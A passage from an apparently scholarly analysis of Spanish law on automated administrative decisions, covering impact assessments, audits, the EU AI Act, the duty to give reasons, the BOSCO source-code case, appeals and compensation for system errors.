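| Publish this information at the electronic office | No, but Royal Decree 203/2021 requires similar information | Yes |

The assessment would be an improvement because an administration can currently automate a procedure without explaining why, which leaves a court little to examine. A written assessment would show whether the administration had considered the effect on citizens. The duty to carry it out would cover simple rule-based programs as well as AI, and it would have the rank of a statute.

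Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico similarly conclude from the Austrian debate that algorithms need quality control before an administration uses them. They suggest basing this control on the European Law Institute's model rules for impact assessments. But paragraph 2 does not specify what result should stop a project, and it does not require anyone outside the administration to review the assessment.

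The omissions are harder to defend. The April draft rewrites the whole of article 41 and would remove the duty to name the responsible bodies. An administration might still name them when describing its arrangements for supervision and accountability, but it would not have to. Paragraph 4 covers who may hear complaints, not who made the decision. The working paper gives no reason for removing these duties. Keeping the present article 41.2 and adding the assessment to it would avoid the problem.

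### What an audit should examine

The draft also leaves out audit, although the term can cover very different checks. The port's audit checks whether the software works and is up to date. The National Security Scheme, which the government approved in 2022, covers the protection of systems and data. Public administrations must follow it when they automate, and it requires a security audit at least every two years for systems in its medium and high categories. A benefits program could pass both audits and still refuse carers in one district more often than equally deserving carers in another.

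An auditor has to look at the training data and the results to find that kind of fault. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a guide to this work in 2020, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*. It covers everything from project management and data to a system's performance in use. The offices warn that developers often concentrate on a numerical measure of performance and neglect fairness, transparency and compliance with the law. They also see a risk when an agency buys a system that its own staff do not understand. An IT department auditing its own program may have trouble seeing either problem.

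Spanish law addresses discrimination, but weakly. Cerrillo-i-Martínez reads article 23 of Law 15/2022, on equal treatment, as requiring public authorities to assess whether their algorithms are biased, but its text refers only to promoting such assessments. Velasco Rico has described the provision as programmatic and somewhat wishful.

### The AI Act and the supervisory agency

The AI Act imposes firmer duties, which depend on the risk a system poses. It bans some practices, imposes detailed requirements on high-risk systems, and requires transparency for others, such as chatbots. Cerrillo Martínez expects many of the AI systems that administrations use to count as high-risk. His examples include systems that decide school admissions, assess eligibility for public services or help manage border control. AI that performs only a narrow procedural task does not count as high-risk, provided it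 does not profile people.

Article 27 requires a public body to assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them. The body must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. For the care grant, the region would have to consider how the system might harm applicants whose families do not fit the usual pattern. Localret's model by-law lets a council combine its own report with an assessment of this kind, which would avoid duplicate work.

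In *Fundamentos normativos y competenciales de la propuesta normativa*, Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico (2025) write that the Act will apply in public administrations within six years of its entry into force, by 2 August 2030. That deadline comes from a transitional rule for high-risk systems already in use before the main obligations begin, and it does not cover new systems. The Commission has proposed postponing those obligations, for the uses described here, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

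The transitional rule gives administrations a reason not to redesign old systems, because a significant design change makes the new obligations apply sooner. Until those obligations apply, article 41.2 may be the strictest prior control on an older benefits system.

The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence monitors compliance with Spanish and European AI rules. Parliament provided for it in the budget law for 2022, and the government approved its statutes in August 2023. It is independent of the administrations it supervises, so it could provide the outside scrutiny that the Treasury's arrangements lack. But its mandate is limited to artificial intelligence, which excludes the program that closes requests after ten days if that program only follows fixed rules. In that case, the department that wrote the program remains its auditor.

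## Reasons, explanations and challenges

A citizen who receives an automated refusal will rarely know who audited the program that produced it. She has only the decision, so her first protection is the administration's duty to give reasons for it.

### The duty to give reasons

Article 35 of Law 39/2015 lists the acts that must contain a statement of reasons, a brief account of the facts and legal grounds. These include acts that limit rights or legitimate interests, depart from the administration's earlier practice, or exercise a discretionary power. Cerrillo-i-Martínez mistakenly places this article in Law 40/2015.

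The list of acts that require reasons is broad, and Rocío Navarro argued in a 2017 book that it covers practically every administrative act. A refusal of a benefit requires reasons, but an automatic receipt for a form doesn't because it limits nobody's rights.

Article 35 does not mention algorithms. A post that Notin (2021) republished from the legal blog Almacén de Derecho concludes that, since the law makes no exception for them, the only open question is how to give the reasons. The decision need not reproduce the program's details if it tells the citizen where to find them. The post also suggests that the reasons may have to include proof that the system passed its audit. Speeding fines provide a precedent. After courts struck down fines because nobody had shown that the radar had passed its periodic checks, the traffic authority began attaching the certificate for those checks to the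 papers that open each case.

### Why an explanation goes further

Cerrillo Martínez distinguishes a statement of reasons from an explanation, which shows why the system reached a particular result and, for example, what data it used. He thinks an explanation goes further and is harder to give.

Suppose a mother of three applies for a discount on her electricity bill that depends partly on the number of children. The program checks a record that still lists two, and refuses her. From a thin statement of reasons, she would learn only that she does not meet the family requirement, and she could do no more than insist that she qualifies. An explanation would show her that the program counted two children and where it found that number, so she could send a birth certificate.

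Cerrillo's description of the law has changed over time. According to the article on Notin, in 2020 he treated knowledge of the algorithm as part of the statement of reasons. In the chapter he completed in October 2024, he wrote that Spanish legislation does not recognise a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision. His 2026 textbook says that the administration must explain its automated decisions, but cites no provision for this. The same passage says only that administrations "should" publish a list of their algorithms, although Royal Decree 203/2021 already requires it, so his wording does not reliably show which duties are legally binding.

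Article 35 could supply the missing legal basis, depending on what counts as the reason for an automated decision. Huergo Lora, in *Informe nacional de España*, argues that an administration uses a program to prepare a decision, never to justify it, and that the decision is lawful if it fits the rules, however the administration reached it. The article on Notin takes the opposite view, that the program's logic is the reason for the decision and the administration must disclose it.

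Huergo's view works well for the electricity discount, where anyone can compare the result with the rules. Even then, article 35 requires the reasons to state the facts as well as the law, and "two children" is a fact, so a careful statement of reasons would give this applicant most of what she needs. His view works less well if a learning system produces a risk score, because no legal rule fixes the correct score and the only way to check it is to examine how the system produced it.

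EU data protection law provides a firmer basis. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions covered by Article 22. In an Austrian credit-scoring case in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Cerrillo's 2026 claim is therefore sound for decisions covered by Article 22. For other decisions, such as those about companies, it depends on a generous reading of article 35.

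Under the non-binding Charter of Digital Rights, citizens would receive reasons in plain language and be told which technology was used. French law, a possible model for a binding rule, requires the administration to state when a decision is based on an algorithm. On request, the administration must also disclose how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, and how it weighted the factors in that person's case. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico describe these rules in the paper that contains their 2025 proposal, but the proposal includes no similar right. It would make administrations publish general information, but the mother would not learn from this that the program had counted two children.

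### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies if:

- the decision relies on the output of a high-risk system
- it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

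The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Its main advantage over article 41 is that it also covers decisions an official makes based on the system's output.

Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La actuación administrativa algorítmica*, expects Article 86 of the AI Act to have very little effect on Spanish administrations for now. The article does not cover programs outside the Act's definition of AI, and he thinks RisCanvi, the system used in Catalan prisons, might be one of them. An administration could also claim that the output only aided the decision and did not determine it. EU or national law may create exceptions, and Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

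Scholars also disagree about whether citizens must ask for an explanation. Adrián Palma Ortigosa thinks they must, while Oriol Mir Puigpelat thinks the administration must explain on its own initiative. Tahirí agrees with Mir, because the European Parliament had proposed a right to "request" an explanation but the final text grants a right to "obtain" one. The difference matters because a citizen who does not know that the administration used AI is unlikely to ask for an explanation. Tahirí would add a specific right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions to Spain's law on common administrative procedure.

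### The BOSCO case

El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* describes BOSCO as a tool that gives electricity retailers information about vulnerable consumers when they process the *bono social*, an electricity discount. The retailers, which are private companies, run the application. It checks whether a customer meets the financial and family requirements set by a 2017 royal decree, and the result determines whether the customer gets the discount.

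In 2018 Civio, a foundation that monitors Spanish public bodies, asked the government for BOSCO's source code. The state's transparency council ordered the release of technical specifications and test results, but not the code, which it accepted was protected by intellectual property. Civio went to court and lost, first before a central administrative court on 30 December 2021 and then before the National High Court on 30 April 2024. The government also argued that disclosure would endanger security.

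The second defeat set off a public debate between Professor Huergo, who defended the judgments, and Professor Ponce Solé, who attacked them. Tahirí Moreno, writing before the final ruling, agreed with Huergo that access to the code was excessive because the decisions were rule-bound and easy to verify.

The Supreme Court disagreed and granted access to the code in judgment 1119/2025, of 11 September 2025. In the passage Cerrillo Martínez quotes, the Court recognises a principle of "algorithmic transparency", which it derives from the constitutional right of access to public records. Administrations must help citizens learn, "to a greater or lesser extent", the main features or the source code of the algorithms that administrations use to make decisions. The phrase "to a greater or lesser extent" leaves room for partial disclosure in other cases.

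The judgment lets outsiders look for faults that affect everyone. If BOSCO mishandled a whole category of families, one competent reader of the code could discover it. Huergo is right that an applicant can check her own result by hand, but many wrongly refused applicants will never do so.

The mother in the example gains much less. The code contains no data about her, so she cannot use it to show that the program counted two children. The judgment also does not give her a hearing or the discount.

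The 2021 judgment against Civio helps her more. The court held that BOSCO's result is an administrative act of the ministry responsible for energy, which the applicant can challenge before the administration and in court. The rules on the discount, however, had provided no hearing before a refusal and no administrative appeal, and had sent unhappy applicants to the consumer complaints service. Tahirí considers this a clear breach of Law 39/2015.

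### Disputes since the judgment

Civio is now testing how far the Supreme Court's ruling extends. In Galicia, it asked for the model behind an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers, and challenged the refusal in the region's High Court. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that the regional government and transparency commission oppose the request, arguing that publication would deprive them of their return on investment and citing unspecified security problems. Civio says the Supreme Court had already dismissed the security argument. Galicia's 2025 AI law has an article on access to information about algorithms.

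The Galician case may be harder than BOSCO, because the code of a rule-based program shows the rules it applies, while a learning system's results depend largely on its weights. The passage Cerrillo quotes mentions an algorithm's features and source code but leaves open whether an administration must also release the weights.

On 10 September 2025, the day before the BOSCO judgment, the Supreme Court also agreed to hear an appeal about the source code of a program that draws lots.

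Tax systems are less transparent. A 2007 regulation keeps the tools that select taxpayers for inspection secret, even from the taxpayers concerned. A bill to strengthen this secrecy lapsed because of a general election, according to El Derecho's *El [mal] uso de los algoritmos por la Administración tributaria*.

### How to challenge a refusal

The ordinary route begins with the body that the administration had to name in advance as responsible for challenges. If that body has a superior, the citizen normally has one month to appeal to the superior, and must do so before going to court. If the decision is already final within the administration, she can ask the same body to reconsider it or go straight to the administrative courts within two months.

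Appeals of this kind correct automated errors. Huergo Lora describes Alfa Premium, a Social Security system that calculates retirement pensions. Before it existed, new pensioners waited months without income, a gap the system has ended. In some cases faulty programming has produced the wrong pension, and an appeal has corrected it.

The appeal corrects only one pension, however, and the faulty program may go on miscalculating others. Article 41 does not oblige the body that decides an appeal to report the fault to the department that maintains the program.

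Judges have the same powers over an automated act as over any other. They can annul it and order whatever is needed to restore the citizen's rights. Huergo thinks judges need to examine the program only if the legality of the result depends on whether the program worked properly.

Cerrillo i Martínez's clearest example is drawing lots for an examining board. Nobody can repeat the draw by hand and expect the same names, so an expert has to check that every candidate had an equal chance, for example by running the program thousands of times and looking at the distribution of results. Similarly, in a large competition for job transfers, each person's post depends on everyone else's application, so an applicant cannot verify the outcome alone.

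### Reviewers who understand the system

Cerrillo Martínez warns that appeal bodies and administrative courts will need enough knowledge to judge the results of algorithms properly. The textbook covers this in one sentence and does not say how they should acquire that knowledge.

It matters little for the mother's appeal, because any official can count three birth certificates. But if a learning system gives an applicant a low employability score, a reviewer would have to ask whether the people in the training data resembled her, how often the system is wrong about people like her, and whether the score measures the criterion set by law. A superior in the same department may have no expert to answer these questions. A court can appoint one, although that takes time and money.

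Paragraph 4 of the 2025 proposal would allow each administration to set up a collegiate body, whose members decide as a group, to resolve complaints about automated actions. These complaints would be optional, replace the ordinary administrative appeals and come before any court case.

The paragraph relies on article 112.2 of Law 39/2015, under which legislation may replace the ordinary appeals in particular fields if the subject is special enough to justify it. Challenges must then go to a collegiate body or commission that takes no hierarchical instructions, which would make it more independent than an official's superior. It could build expertise by seeing many complaints about the same systems, and might notice a fault that looks like bad luck in any single file. If "optional" means that the citizen may go directly to court, she would also avoid an appeal that is often compulsory today.

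None of this is certain, because paragraph 4 does not require any member to understand software or give the body express power to inspect code or order the repair of a faulty program. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico do not comment on the paragraph. The paragraph's wording closely follows Spain's system of transparency complaints, which has a mixed record. The state's council refused to give Civio the BOSCO code, and Galicia's commission is defending secrecy in court.

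The greater weakness is that each administration may decline to create the body. A small town might lack the money, and a large department with a troublesome system might prefer to avoid expert scrutiny. Two people with the same complaint could then have very different chances of an informed review, depending on where they live.

People without access to a specialist body could still use the ordinary appeals, but the draft also removes the duty to name in advance the body responsible for challenges. Law 39/2015 partly makes up for this by requiring the notice of a decision to state which appeals are available and where to lodge them. Parliament could fix the main problem by making a specialist body compulsory for systems with serious effects and letting small administrations share one.

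### When an automated decision is invalid

According to the article on Notin, Spanish courts hold that a citizen cannot defend herself against an act that lacks the reasons the law requires, because she cannot contest grounds she does not know. Such an act is normally voidable, so she must challenge it in time. It is void from the start if a fundamental right is at stake, as in proceedings to impose a penalty.

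The article concludes that an administration cannot use a learning system whose decisions it cannot explain. Ponce reaches the same conclusion for discretionary decisions. Tahirí agrees for decisions against the citizen, but expects the obstacle to disappear as systems become easier to interpret. He adds that officials often decide cases with copied formulas, so it is unfair to compare machines with the ideal official. Still, a system that writes fluent reasons does not necessarily solve the problem, because those reasons may differ from what produced the result.

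A missing hearing is a less certain ground for challenge. Article 82 of Law 39/2015 lets people see the file and respond before the final decision, but the administration may skip the hearing if it relies only on facts and evidence that the applicant supplied. That exception is difficult to apply to BOSCO if a refusal is based on government records the applicant has not seen. Tahirí Moreno argues that omitting the hearing before an unfavourable automated decision violates the right to good administration and could make the decision invalid. Under his remedy, the program could grant applications immediately, but a refusal would be only a proposal until the applicant had replied.

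Tahirí and Huergo disagree about mistakes made before a procedure opens. If an algorithm selects a taxpayer for inspection on discriminatory grounds and the inspection uncovers a real offence, Huergo thinks the flawed selection will rarely undo the penalty. Tahirí thinks a breach of fundamental rights at that stage should make the penalty void. He would therefore put the algorithm's result in the case file, since the taxpayer would otherwise have no way of proving discrimination. He cites a 2023 Supreme Court judgment that gave a civil servant access to the preliminary inquiries about him.

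Huergo Lora knew of no Spanish judgment that had annulled an act for lack of special safeguards for algorithms, though he expected one in time. He also fears that officials will avoid useful systems if every procedural slip can overturn a decision. That is a reasonable objection to annulling decisions over minor formalities, but a weaker one to requiring reasons and hearings, which officials must already provide when they decide without a computer.

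Cerrillo's textbook says that review after the event can test whether an automated decision is valid. It does not say which defects make one invalid.

### Compensation for system errors

Cerrillo Martínez writes that administrations must take measures to prevent wrong decisions caused by faulty design or poor data, because automation can spread the harm to many people. He does not discuss who pays for the damage when those measures fail.

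As Huergo explains, the general rules on public liability make a Spanish administration directly liable for damage caused by the normal or abnormal operation of its services, unless the victim has a legal duty to bear that damage. This applies whether an official or a computer made the decision. The administration pays first and may then claim against the software's manufacturer. It must also recover the money from an official who acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

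The victim must show an actual loss that can be valued in money, and normally has a year to claim. Annulling the decision does not by itself entitle her to compensation. Law 40/2015 also excludes damage that nobody could have foreseen or avoided given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An administration might use that defence for an unexpected failure of a learning system, but hardly for an out-of-date record or an ordinary programming mistake.

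The mother lost the discount she should have received. If it was worth €10 a month and the error lasted nine months, she could claim €90, but few people would go through a formal procedure for that amount. If the same error affected 20,000 households, they would lose €1.8 million in total and probably never recover most of it.
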